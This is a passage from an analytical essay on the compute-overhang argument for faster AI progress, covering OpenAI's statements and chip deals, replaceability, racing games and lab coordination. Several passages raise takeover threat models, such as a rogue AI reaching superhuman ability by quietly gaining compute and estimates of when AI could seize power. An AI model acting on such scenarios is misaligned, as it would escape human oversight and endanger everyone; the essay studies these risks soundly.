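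OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". The system can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, also from September, interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

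Naam's reading and OpenAI's announcement can both be correct, because an AI can become much better at tasks people have already defined while improving little at open-ended research. Open-ended research may matter more for the feedback loop, since copies of an AI that still depend on people for ideas would soon have to wait for them.

METR's work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, comes closer to measuring software progress. The Decoder reported that 82 improvements had together made training 33 times faster, or about five doublings in speed. People needed roughly 16 hours for each further 1 percent improvement, mostly because many of their ideas failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions.

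The contest is small and its easiest improvements had already been found before the AIs began, so it may be a harder test than much of the research at an AI company. But AGIs in a software explosion would also have to keep improving software after the easy gains were gone. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps someone pick apples. Several researchers had observed that today's agents pick only the low-hanging fruit. If so, spare hardware adds little danger yet, because running more copies of an agent wouldn't find the harder improvements, just as adding robots of the same height wouldn't help reach the higher apples.

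In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate the strength of the whole loop in which better AI increases research output, which in turn improves AI. They multiply the elasticities of the steps, where an elasticity is the percentage by which one step changes when the step before it changes by 1 percent. Suppose 10 percent better AI raises research output by 5 percent, and that makes AI another 6 percent better. The next round adds 3.6 percent, and the effect dies away. If each round added more than the one before, progress would keep accelerating by itself. From a rough calculation, they conclude that such loops are not yet strong enough for this but seem to be getting stronger.

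Their result describes AI research in which people still do much of the work, so it doesn't contradict Davidson and Houlden's estimate that r will probably be above 1 once AI does all the research. They also distinguish between AI improving at tests of AI research and improving at valuable work in general, since a company might see rapid gains in the first without much change in the second.

### When scarce chips would slow takeoff

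Scarce hardware still slows takeoff if research depends on large experiments, because then even an unlimited number of AGIs cannot speed up research much. It also slows takeoff if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software performance takes a month. Software improves about 30-fold in the first year, but progress then slows, and further rapid progress requires more chips. If a company had so little hardware that each doubling took four times as long, the same improvement would take more than three years.

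A takeoff that depends on new chips would be safer in another way too. Greenblatt and Mallen point out that a developer who needed to greatly expand chip production would have to work with many other companies. The world would see how powerful AI had become, factories would take years to build, and the Netherlands, home of the company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, would have some influence. If a software explosion happened inside one company, nobody else might have a chance to notice or influence it.

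But they think AI could probably become capable of seizing power before anyone used it to raise chip production more than tenfold above trend. They put the chance that this is feasible at about 75 percent, if AI surpasses the best human experts before 2040, and the chance that it happens at about 60 percent. Greenblatt gave about even odds that a self-sustaining software explosion was possible. A reader objected that past progress came from more hardware, more spending and better algorithms together, and saw no reason for algorithms to start outpacing the other two just as AI became dangerous.

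If the reader is right, scaling AI while chips are scarce could add years to takeoff, provided it does not also cause companies to build more chips. If software progress accelerates by itself, a tenfold shortage of hardware is more likely to add months, and the developer who caused the shortage will have brought AGI forward by about two years to gain them. AI companies could learn more about which is likely by giving some research teams a tenth of their usual compute and measuring how much less they achieve.

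## How OpenAI used the argument while seeking more chips

OpenAI is the developer most closely associated with the overhang argument, and since 2023 it has tried to get far more chips. Critics see a contradiction, but whether there is one depends on exactly what Altman claimed and what the extra chips would do.

### From a preference to a strategy

In January 2023, about a month before OpenAI published its plans, Altman told the journalist Connie Loizos that "the safest world, the one I most hope for" combined short timelines with a slow takeoff (*Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*). His answer did not mention computing power.

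He wanted change to be gradual, with companies releasing weak systems early so that people and institutions could get used to them while the stakes were low, instead of facing a very powerful AGI all at once. He called ChatGPT, then about two months old, "very weak and imperfect" and expected to improve it a little at a time. He also hoped the world would have several AGIs, so that nobody became too powerful, and he thought competition was good at least until AGI arrived. His support for competition fits poorly with his claim a month later that short timelines make coordination easier, because competition tends to attract more developers, and larger groups find it harder to agree.

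The February statement added the overhang argument in a note. Altman hedged each step of it. He attributed the ranking to "many of us", wrote that short timelines "seem" better for coordination, and called a slower takeoff only "more likely". He did not estimate how large the overhang was, how much an earlier AGI would shrink it, or how many years of preparation he would give up.

Another note suggests why Altman expected coordination to be easier. AGI seemed to require huge amounts of compute, so the world would know who was working on it, and he counted this among the "gifts" that developers had received. Hadshar and Lintz added that in 2023 there were only a handful of leading laboratories, all Western, and that most acknowledged AI could be dangerous. They thought there might be many more later, as profits grew, costs fell and staff left to start their own companies. This reason for moving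 quickly, like the one about overhang, therefore depends on computing power staying expensive.

In the main text, OpenAI also argued for gradual change, but it repeated the case for early releases that Altman had made to Loizos and didn't mention overhang. It warned that an AGI able to speed up its own development could cause major changes surprisingly quickly. OpenAI expected the final stages of the transition to go fast even if it began slowly, and thought developers would probably need to slow down together at critical moments. So even in 2023, the company did not expect a shortage of hardware to keep takeoff slow until the end.

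Altman was blunter that spring in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, he asked Fridman to imagine a takeoff that began either next year or in twenty years and lasted either one year or ten. Fridman felt that sooner was safer, and Altman agreed. Altman was "very afraid of the fast takeoffs" and thought a slow one would be harder to get if timelines were long. He said OpenAI tried to push for a world with short timelines and a slow takeoff, and made its decisions to have the most impact in such a world.

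In the note, Altman had only ranked possible futures. Here he described how the company made decisions, which comes closer to the strong conclusion that hurrying is good on balance. But a company can also push for a slow takeoff by releasing its systems in small steps, and he did not say whether he meant that or hurrying. OpenAI also did not always act as if sooner were better. A reader of the February statement pointed out that OpenAI, in its paper on GPT-4, described postponing the model's release to avoid accelerating AI development.

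Altman told Fridman that language models were probably only part of the way to AGI and that researchers were still missing important ideas, though he could also believe that a much later GPT would reach AGI with only small new ones. If big ideas were missing, software was the bottleneck, and in that case new chip factories would enlarge the overhang.

### How Alexander and Soares replied

Scott Alexander responded before GPT-4 came out, in the Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He compared OpenAI to an oil company that promises to do everything environmentalists want as soon as climate change becomes a real threat. He admitted that an AI company has better reasons to wait, since each ton of carbon does some harm, while AI may become dangerous only after it reaches a certain level.

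Alexander objected that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline", meaning they use up time people need to prepare. A year before he wrote, forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected human-level AI around 2040 and superintelligence around 2043, which left alignment researchers twenty years. They had since moved their superintelligence forecast to 2031, which left eight years, though Alexander suspected they had overreacted to recent progress.

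If the forecasters were right, and if faster research had caused the whole change in their forecasts, people had lost twelve years. The earlier forecasts put three years between human-level AI and superintelligence. If a year in that period is worth ten earlier ones, the ratio Christiano suggested for some safety work, the period would have to grow by about sixteen months to make up for the loss. No single company caused all of that change.

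Alexander also noticed that OpenAI's case for gradual change does not support moving fast. A company that wanted society to adapt to each system would wait to release the next one until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could from the last. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Defending that pace requires another argument, and Alexander guessed that one of OpenAI's was about compute.

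He reconstructed it by imagining an AI with an IQ of 200, which people could probably handle and learn from, and one with an IQ of 1,000, which they might not be able to handle. People would want as much time as possible between the two. If researchers work hard on AI now, they will find most of the easy algorithmic improvements themselves, and further progress will require much larger computers. Those take time to pay for and build, and a terrorist group or rogue AI that ordered a billion dollars' worth would probably attract attention. If researchers do little now, the AI with an IQ of 200 could find the easy improvements by itself and reach 1,000 without anyone noticing.

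Alexander's version leads to the same advice as Altman's note, but for a different reason. Altman worried about chips accumulating before AGI arrives, while in Alexander's version the danger comes from software improvements that nobody has found yet. Alexander's version also depends more on hardware growing slowly afterward. Someone who accepts it has a reason to research algorithms and a strong reason not to finance chip factories.

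The point about attracting attention is weaker now. A billion-dollar computer would have been remarkable in 2023, but Anthropic alone now spends nearly $10 billion a quarter, so another billion-dollar order would be much easier to overlook.

Alexander doubted that this was a good exchange. Alignment researchers told him they already had plenty of work to do on existing systems. One said that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. The plan also required companies to become cautious just when their products were most profitable, and governments to respond sensibly to the first real scare. OpenAI promises in its charter that if another safety-conscious project gets close to AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. Alexander welcomed the promise but wanted OpenAI to specify who would decide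 when it applied.

Before publication, Altman sent a draft to outsiders including Nate Soares and Christiano. Soares later published his comments. He praised the passages about caution and the charter's promise, but he did not think that releasing weak systems would smooth out the changes ahead. He expected the sharpest jumps to come from the technology itself, whatever schedule companies followed for their releases. He also felt that Altman had reworded some sentences to accommodate other people's views without really engaging with their arguments.

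Soares thought research on making AI more capable had run so far ahead of alignment that, if it stopped in 2023, alignment researchers would still need many years to catch up, for instance in working out what happens inside existing models. If he was right, the years before takeoff are much more valuable than people making the overhang argument assume, and giving up an early year to gain part of a later one would be a large sacrifice.

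Another reader of Altman's statement accepted that short timelines could help developers coordinate, but only if the developers worked at it. To this reader, ChatGPT seemed to have both shortened timelines and intensified the race. That is a problem for the first of Altman's two reasons, because a company usually brings AGI closer by building something impressive, and impressive products attract competitors, who make coordination harder.

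### A limit on yearly progress

Three months after the statement, Altman and fellow OpenAI founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed a more direct way to get a slow takeoff. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), they wrote that AI systems might exceed experts in most fields within ten years. They suggested that governments could set up a project for the leading developers to join, or that the developers could agree to limit how much the best systems' capabilities grow each year. An international authority, modeled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, could enforce such an agreement partly by tracking each project's compute and energy use.

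The proposal does not mention overhang. If developers could agree on such a limit, the limit itself would slow takeoff, so they would not need to build AGI early to slow it. An early start would still matter if the agreement were likely to fail, or if it were possible only while there were few developers.

A limit that restricted AI systems but not chips could also create an overhang. Suppose developers agree that the largest training run can double in size each year, while the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold. After five years, the stock would be about three times as large relative to the largest run as it was at the start, so a developer who broke the agreement could make a much larger jump. In the later discussion of Lovely's article, the commenter who had wanted to push every technology forward raised the same worry about a fixed limit of 10²⁶ calculations per training run. The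 commenter thought that if the limit lasted a decade or more, a rogue group could suddenly build something far more powerful than anyone else had.

OpenAI's proposed limit on yearly AI progress would work best if chip growth also slowed, or if an authority could enforce the limit for as long as the extra chips existed. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thought that stopping superintelligence would require something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail. They pointed out that superintelligence gets cheaper to build each year and that a growing number of groups are trying to build it. These trends are also the reason to fear an overhang, and they would make the limit harder to enforce.

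### Up to $7 trillion for chip factories

In February 2024, a year after the statement, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising as much as $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Reports of his plans in the Middle East had begun to appear after OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023. According to GZERO Media's *Sam Altman's chip ambitions*, the venture was code-named Tigris, and Altman hoped it would add another major manufacturer to an industry that depended heavily on companies in Taiwan and South Korea.

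Garrison Lovely published his criticism in Obsolete the next day. He found the claim about coordination far from obvious but focused on compute. Altman had implied that a shortage of chips would slow takeoff, and Lovely argued that an enormous investment in factories would remove that constraint. He did not believe Altman would raise $7 trillion, but he estimated that even 1 percent of it would have nearly doubled the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment.

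OpenAI had argued that safety and capabilities research are hard to separate, and that its best safety work came from its most capable models. Lovely granted that this may be true of some research, since a scientist who makes a model better may also learn how it works. But cheaper compute speeds up AI without necessarily teaching researchers anything. Even someone who thinks OpenAI's research makes people safer would need a separate reason to support building more chip factories.

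Lovely also noted that Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the board members who voted to remove Altman, had reviewed drafts of the 2023 statement. He suspected that the chip plans had added to their tension with Altman, but did not claim that the plans had caused the firing.

A reader discussing Obsolete's article quoted another critic, who thought the plan destroyed OpenAI's whole justification for its strategy because a company could not multiply the world's investment in hardware and then say it had to hurry because of the overhang. The critic also objected to building the factories in the Emirates and wanted any new ones to be in friendly countries. That objection bears on Altman's other reason, because if more governments control large supplies of advanced chips, more of them have to join any agreement to slow down.

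### Could both positions be right?

Defenders of the plan have offered several ways to reconcile it with the 2023 statement, the simplest being that the plan was mostly an aspiration. The commenter who had worried about a fixed limit on training runs took this view, and nobody has suggested that Altman came close to raising the full amount. If he failed, the plan itself added few chips to the overhang. But it is still evidence about his priorities, because an executive seriously worried about surplus hardware would be unlikely to spend months looking for money to make more.

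Others argued that the new chips would never sit idle, because developers would immediately use them to train and run AI. But chips in use still count towards the overhang. If they were harmless, AGI could safely arrive in 2040, in a world with a thousand times as many chips, as long as all of them were busy running weaker systems, and there would be no reason in Altman's note to prefer an early arrival. His case for an early arrival depends on a large stock of chips being dangerous even when people are using it, in which case his own factories would add to the danger.

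The same commenter thought that whatever part of the plan succeeded would probably have happened anyway. That might excuse OpenAI from responsibility for the extra chips, but it does little to explain why Altman tried to raise the money, since he presumably believed the industry would build too few chips without him. The plan would still conflict with the argument if the factories opened too late to add to the overhang, because they would then speed up takeoff.

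Altman may also have changed his mind, and Lovely said he would be glad to hear from him if so. The 2023 note did not commit OpenAI to keeping hardware scarce, and Altman could think an overhang undesirable while caring more about something else. By 2024, he had another strong reason to want chips, because demand had outgrown supply and OpenAI could not train larger models or serve more customers without them. In a second interview with Fridman, he predicted that compute would be "the currency of the future" and perhaps the most precious commodity in the world, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. Someone with that view would probably see a chip shortage as a problem to solve rather than a safety measure.

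### The deals of 2025

OpenAI went on to get chips by other means. The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Altman on October 17, 2025, for Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, and remarked on how many deals the company had made in the previous two months or so. Lovely, looking back at his article, thought it had "aged quite well". He put the compute deals OpenAI secured in 2025 at up to $1.5 trillion.

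That is about a fifth of the sum in the 2024 reports. It is an upper limit on what the company may eventually buy, so actual spending could be much lower. Still, it is roughly twice what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest in 2026.

Suppliers cannot fill orders as large as OpenAI's from existing chips. They have to build more data centers and produce more chips, and they can borrow and invest more easily when a large customer has promised to buy. The deals of 2025 therefore probably led to much of the expansion in chip production that Altman had wanted from his own factories, although other companies own the factories. OpenAI's purchases might have fit the 2023 statement quite well if the company had only outbid other users for existing chips.

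### What Altman and OpenAI said later

In December 2024, Altman guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people expected and "matter much less". TIME reported that he thought the world would go on mostly as before for a while, with faster growth, and that a "long continuation" would lead from AGI to superintelligence. He was now forecasting the combination he had called safest in 2023, short timelines and a slow takeoff.

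The Decoder described a similar change at OpenAI. In a blog post on safety, the company wrote that it no longer expected AGI to arrive in one dramatic breakthrough and now saw its development as a continuous process of small improvements. This was less of a change than it sounds, because the 2023 statement had already called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence".

If OpenAI expects continuous progress, it has less reason to give up years of preparation to avoid a sudden jump, unless early scaling is what made progress continuous.

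In 2025, Altman went further, writing in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started", a line quoted in *Thanks For the Memos*. He made a similar remark in an interview published by CEO Interviews. When the interviewer joked that the singularity had begun on January 1, Altman said it did feel as though "we are somehow in the takeoff".

Altman may have meant this loosely, because OpenAI did not claim in 2025 to have built AGI. But if takeoff has begun, speeding up can no longer trade time before takeoff for a slower takeoff. On Altman's own account, then, his 2023 reason for wanting AGI soon no longer applies, and his preference for a slow takeoff is now a reason to slow down.

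OpenAI came close to drawing that conclusion in *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), though the document does not mention overhang. The company wrote that safety research could help the world decide whether "the whole field should slow development" as AI systems get closer to improving themselves. It also asked the leading laboratories to share what they learn about new risks and find ways to make the race less intense.

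OpenAI also left open how fast takeoff will be. It described one school of thought in which AI spreads like earlier technologies and society has a chance to adapt, and another in which superintelligence develops at a speed that people have never experienced and ordinary regulation cannot keep up. The company recommended preparing for both. It expected daily life to feel "surprisingly constant" despite rapid progress over the next few years. In the faster case, though, it thought companies would have to work closely with several governments, particularly on the risks of AI that improves itself.

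One figure in the same document suggests that scarce hardware would do little to slow takeoff. OpenAI estimated that the cost of a given level of intelligence had been falling about 40-fold a year. If that continued after the first AGI, its owner could run 1,600 times as many copies for the same money after two years. The estimate probably won't hold for every kind of task, and some of the past decline may have come from price cuts rather than better technology. Even at a tenth of that pace, fourfold a year, the owner could run 16 times as many copies after two years.

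### What became of the argument

OpenAI has not formally withdrawn the argument. An archived copy of Altman's 2023 post shows that the company updated it on October 28, 2025, and added a warning that the information about OpenAI's corporate structure was out of date. The company added no such warning to the passage about timelines and takeoff.

OpenAI has continued to argue for early releases. In an interview with the investment firm a16z, Altman said that society and technology have to evolve together and that a company cannot "just drop the thing at the end". OpenAI has also continued to say that developers may need to slow down near the most dangerous stage. This idea appears in the February 2023 statement, in a different form in the May 2023 proposal, and again in November 2025.

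OpenAI did not rely on the overhang claim in either of the two later policy documents, and its investments have worked against that claim. OpenAI seems to have kept its preference for an early and gradual arrival but stopped acting on the claim that scarce hardware would make the arrival gradual.

The growing supply of chips also makes a late slowdown harder. Suppose the leading companies agree to stop training stronger models for six months, just before AI can take over their research. If their compute is tripling every year, they will have about 1.7 times as much when they start again. If it were doubling only every two years, they would have about 1.2 times as much. During the halt they could use the chips to serve customers or test existing models for dangerous behavior, but they could switch the chips back to training within days. A company that plans to hurry now and slow down later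 has a particular reason to keep hardware growth modest, because every additional chip increases what a competitor can gain by breaking the agreement.

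## What one developer can claim: replaceability and racing

Premise 6 is that a single developer can make takeoff more gradual by hurrying. Hadshar and Lintz suggested that the leading laboratory in a race might therefore do best to use up all the available overhang itself, accepting shorter timelines in return for steadier progress. They thought this was most likely to be right if using up the overhang brings AGI only a little closer or makes takeoff much longer.

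People who defend a company's haste often add that somebody else would soon do the same thing. Hadshar and Lintz similarly argued that if one laboratory holds a model back, another may release something like it later, and the public then faces a larger jump. But if others would have used up the overhang anyway, the company does little good by getting there first, as well as little harm.

### If others would do the same thing

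Suppose a laboratory brings the next level of AI A years closer, and a fraction f of that speed-up would have happened without it. The laboratory is then responsible for losing (1 − f)A years of early time and adding (1 − f)(1 − x)A years of late time. Both quantities shrink by the same factor, 1 − f, so it cancels out of the break-even formula, and a late year must still be worth more than 1/(1 − x) early ones.

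The same happens if we count copies. In the hard world of the earlier example, the software for AGI would be ready in 2060, and hurrying brings it forward to 2056. The table shows how much of the change one laboratory can claim.

| Share that would have happened anyway (f) | Arrival without the laboratory | Early time it costs | Copies without it | Copies with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2060 | 4 years | 1,024 | 256 |
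| 0.5 | 2058 | 2 years | 512 | 256 |
| 0.75 | 2057 | 1 year | About 360 | 256 |
| 1 | 2056 | None | 256 | 256 |

A company cannot claim the benefit in the first row and the cost in the last. If f is 1, its work changes neither the benefit nor the cost, and it needs another reason to do the work, such as profit. Uncertainty about f doesn't change this, because a company that thinks f is equally likely to be 0 or 1 should halve both its expected benefit and cost.

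In practice, a rival usually does the same thing after a delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. This is an executive's estimate, not a measurement. If a rival would have matched the leader three months later, the leader can claim at most three months of the speed-up, unless it also makes its rivals go faster. With Christiano's x of 0.5, people would lose three months before the late period and gain six weeks during it.

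The factor cancels only if the replacement would have reached AGI in the same way. Suppose one laboratory reaches AGI by finding a missing method, while its rivals would have reached it on the same date by financing new chip factories. The laboratory would then have left a smaller overhang than its rivals would have. To use this defence, a company has to show that it adds less to the supply of chips than its competitors would. This would be difficult for OpenAI, which has tried to finance an enormous expansion of that supply.

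### What a different leader could change

There are other reasons to want a particular company in front. It might be more careful than its rivals, do safety research that requires the strongest models, or make better decisions about releases.

A careful leader could slow down once the danger is close. In a 2026 essay on restraint, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself, calls this "burning a lead". Suppose a company gets six months ahead and later spends all six on safety while its rivals catch up. Dangerous AI then arrives when it would have anyway, so x is 0 and the company has turned six months of early time into late time. That is the best exchange possible under the formula. But during those months, only the company's staff and anyone it lets in can study its strongest systems.

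The plan fails if the company doesn't slow down when the time comes, or if its rivals have sped up to match it. Carlsmith notes that when everybody is racing, even if only to gain a lead they can later give up, that lead may amount to little time. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of Anthropic, includes a recent example of a company giving up part of its lead. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the company had held back its model Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. But keeping a model from customers does not by itself slow research on its successor.

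Katja Grace of AI Impacts doubts that the leader's character matters much. If nobody knows how to give a superhuman AI acceptable values, the good intentions of the people who switch it on will make little difference. Grace suspects people commonly overrate having someone who shares their values do a job, though she would still "pay a lot to be in the room to try".

She also built a simple model in which two developers divide their effort between safety and capabilities. In one example, the rival puts no effort into safety, an unsafe AGI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and half of each developer's safety work also benefits the other. The other developer's best choice is to work only on safety, even though this gives up any chance of being first, because getting the rival halfway to full safety is worth more than an even chance of winning with an unsafe system. Grace considers her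 models flawed, and the best choice depends on the numbers, but the example shows that a developer can make people safer without being in the lead.

The same is true of research on the strongest models. Amodei wants leading companies to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, as NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains. If companies agreed, people could study the strongest models without working for a company trying to build stronger ones.

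Anthropic also hopes to influence its competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. He has asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then usually take more interest in those practices. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and calls it a cool dynamic, but he notes that Amodei himself admits a company can set such an example from second place.

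Some of these arguments may be good, but none depends on unused hardware. A careful leader would be just as valuable if the world's stock of chips never grew. A company that appeals to its own carefulness has to show separately, with evidence about how it behaves, that it is careful.

### When rivals speed up in response

A striking release may lead rivals to raise more money, move staff and spend less time on testing. The calculation so far leaves out these reactions. Let g be the extra speed-up they cause, as a fraction of the laboratory's own. The laboratory then brings the next level of AI closer by (1 − f + g)A years, which is more than its own speed-up of A years if g is larger than f.

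For example, suppose a laboratory speeds up by one year, half of which would have happened anyway, and its rivals respond by adding nine months. People lose 15 months of early time. If x is still 0.5, they gain seven and a half months of late time, so they still give up two early months for each late one. But rivals who have raised money and ordered chips will probably keep racing when AI becomes dangerous, which makes x larger. If x rises to 0.8, people gain only three months, and a late year has to be worth five early ones for the trade to break even.

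The response to ChatGPT fits this description. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Google announced a competing chatbot, Bard, the following February, and in April it merged its two main AI research groups. Google had already built a comparable language model, LaMDA, by 2021, so OpenAI was probably quite replaceable as a developer of the technology. It seems to have had more effect on how quickly Google turned its research into products. The episode suggests that g was above zero, but we can't tell how large it was because nobody knows when Google would have done these things otherwise.

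Later evidence is also mostly judgment. Mowshowitz believes that Anthropic's racing to superintelligence leads others to race too. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, attribute some of the recent leaps in AI to competition between companies. Neither estimates how much slower progress would have been with less competition.

In late 2026, two leading companies slowed parts of their work, which gave some indication of how rivals react to restraint. OpenAI said its September pause had hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, and Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18, as Freedom Bunker reported. Google must have begun work on those models well before then, so this doesn't show that it sped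 up in response. But the other two companies' caution evidently didn't stop it from releasing models.

### Whether rivals are certain to race

The claim that others would do it anyway treats their plans as fixed, but those plans may depend on what each developer expects the others to do. AI Impacts illustrates this with a game in which two players each own ten units of wealth and can pay one unit to build a powerful AI. If either builds, there is a 50 percent chance that both lose everything. If they avoid that loss and only one built, the builder takes the other's ten units. The table shows the first player's average result.

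| | The other player does not build | The other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| You do not build | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

Each player does best by copying the other, whereas in an ordinary arms race building is always the better choice. If p is the chance of disaster, building alone gives 9 − 20p on average, which is worse than the 0 from not building when p is above 45 percent. Building against a rival who builds gives −10p − 1, which is better than the −10 from not building when p is below 90 percent. So with these payoffs, each player does best by always building if p is below 45 percent, never building if it is above 90 percent, and copying the other if it is in between.

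Grace made up the payoffs, so the thresholds don't apply to real companies. Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion with different numbers. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival will rush, you have a reason to rush too. If it won't, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, and winning may not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave.

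In such a situation, f depends partly on what companies say and do. A company that announces its rivals are certain to race gives them a reason to do so. But Carlsmith warns that some developers may not believe in the danger and would race whatever the others did. For them, evidence of the danger would matter more than a rival's promise to hold back.

### Few, Western and cautious

Altman's other reason for wanting AGI soon was that developers would find it easier to coordinate. In Hadshar and Lintz's version of this claim, the developers leading the field in 2023 were few, Western and fairly cautious, and less careful companies might replace them if AGI took much longer.

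By late 2026, the group was already less exclusively Western. If Amodei's estimate is right, an agreement among American companies would have gained them about a year at most before Chinese developers caught up. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) notes that advocates of AI safety also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and customize until few safeguards remain. An agreement among a few leading companies would not stop people from doing this.

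The willingness to coordinate had grown much more than the number of leading companies had. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI could soon automate AI research, and that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools that a slowdown would need, which they believed did not yet exist. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

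In a September essay, Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development. He proposed outside evaluators, coordination among AI companies in democratic countries with limited exemptions from competition law, and talks with other governments, especially China's. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four largest AI laboratories had endorsed slower development within nine hours. Nothing comparable happened in 2023, when there were fewer companies to persuade.

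Turning this agreement into rules was harder. Huamani and Chan listed competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House at the end of September, but Ya Libnan reported in December that eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were no new laws or real enforcement. By then Amodei had called for binding legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Altman and Greg Brockman had also proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people.

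The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a dialogue on superintelligence, as Stan reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries aimed to warn each other of serious incidents, exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and keep human judgment in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). These measures could be first steps towards an agreement on the speed of AI development, but they do not limit it. Bessent also said that neither country should have any illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

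Between 2023 and 2026, coordination became harder because more developers were near the front, but easier because stronger AI had made their leaders and staff more willing to act. Hadshar and Lintz looked mainly at the number of developers and how careful they were. The number matters, but a small group that doesn't feel threatened may not want to agree on anything.

Defenders of short timelines could reply that the danger will become visible shortly before AGI whenever it arrives, so the fair comparison is between the companies that would exist at that point if AGI came early and those that would exist if it came late. This makes the case for coordinating early stronger. Carlsmith notes that companies currently need large data centers and chips from a very narrow supply chain, which makes an agreement easier to monitor. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level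 of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leader stopped, a group with a tenth of its compute could catch up in a little over two years, and a group with a hundredth in about four and a half.

But an early AGI also leaves less time to create the tools the employees asked for, such as ways for rival countries to check that neither is training a forbidden model. AI Impacts adds that relations between countries and public opinion can change within a few years, so even a short delay may allow an agreement that was impossible before. The progress that makes timelines short also attracts competitors. The claim that coordination is easier early is plausible for the supply of chips, but much weaker as a prediction about politics.

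### Whether the argument is an excuse

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares call the overhang argument Altman's "excuse" for rushing ahead. They think his later efforts to build far more hardware showed the excuse was hollow. They cite this as an example of how executives "latch onto whatever argument they think might fly", and advise against giving an argument more weight because an executive made it.

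Grace's version is less personal. AI Impacts distinguished actions that are good on almost any view from plans that are good only if a specific, complicated theory is right and terrible if it is wrong. Slowing a dangerous technology seems to belong to the first group and racing to build it to the second. Grace listed several reasons she found plausible for why faster progress might be safer, including smoother progress and the chance to save a slowdown for later. But she knew of no decisive analysis of any of them and thought people should lean towards the safer kind of action when they have not thought hard about the alternative.

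The overhang argument depends to a fairly extreme degree on a specific theory. If each of its six premises had an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all six were true would be about 26 percent. That figure underestimates how likely the weak conclusion is, because the premises can be partly true. But the strong conclusion, that haste is good on balance, needs all six to hold to a considerable degree.

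None of this shows that any premise is false, since people can have selfish reasons for saying true things. The argument's history also suggests that nobody invented it to excuse a company. Hanson published his version in 1994, and Shulman and Sandberg published theirs in 2010, five years before OpenAI existed. Carlsmith wants a serious effort to restrain AI development, yet he lists overhangs among the ways restraint could do harm.

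People who call for a slowdown face the same accusation. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, described Amodei's proposals as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Amodei published his second essay eleven days after Anthropic went public and raised $81.3 billion. Tech Trenches adds that the shares rose about 7 percent that morning, although a change in stock indexes may have caused some of the rise. If a financial motive refuted an argument, it would refute the case for slowing down as well as the case for hurrying.

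Motives matter when an argument depends on numbers that nobody can check. The carry-over fraction, the value of a late year and the chance that a rival would have done the same are guesses, and a company that earns more by moving fast has a reason to guess in its own favor. Its estimates therefore deserve less weight than those of people with nothing to gain, even if its logic is sound. One reader of Hadshar and Lintz's essay, who had tried several times to explain the argument to people concerned about AI risk, expected outsiders to dismiss it as motivated reasoning even if it was correct.

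### What a sincere believer would do

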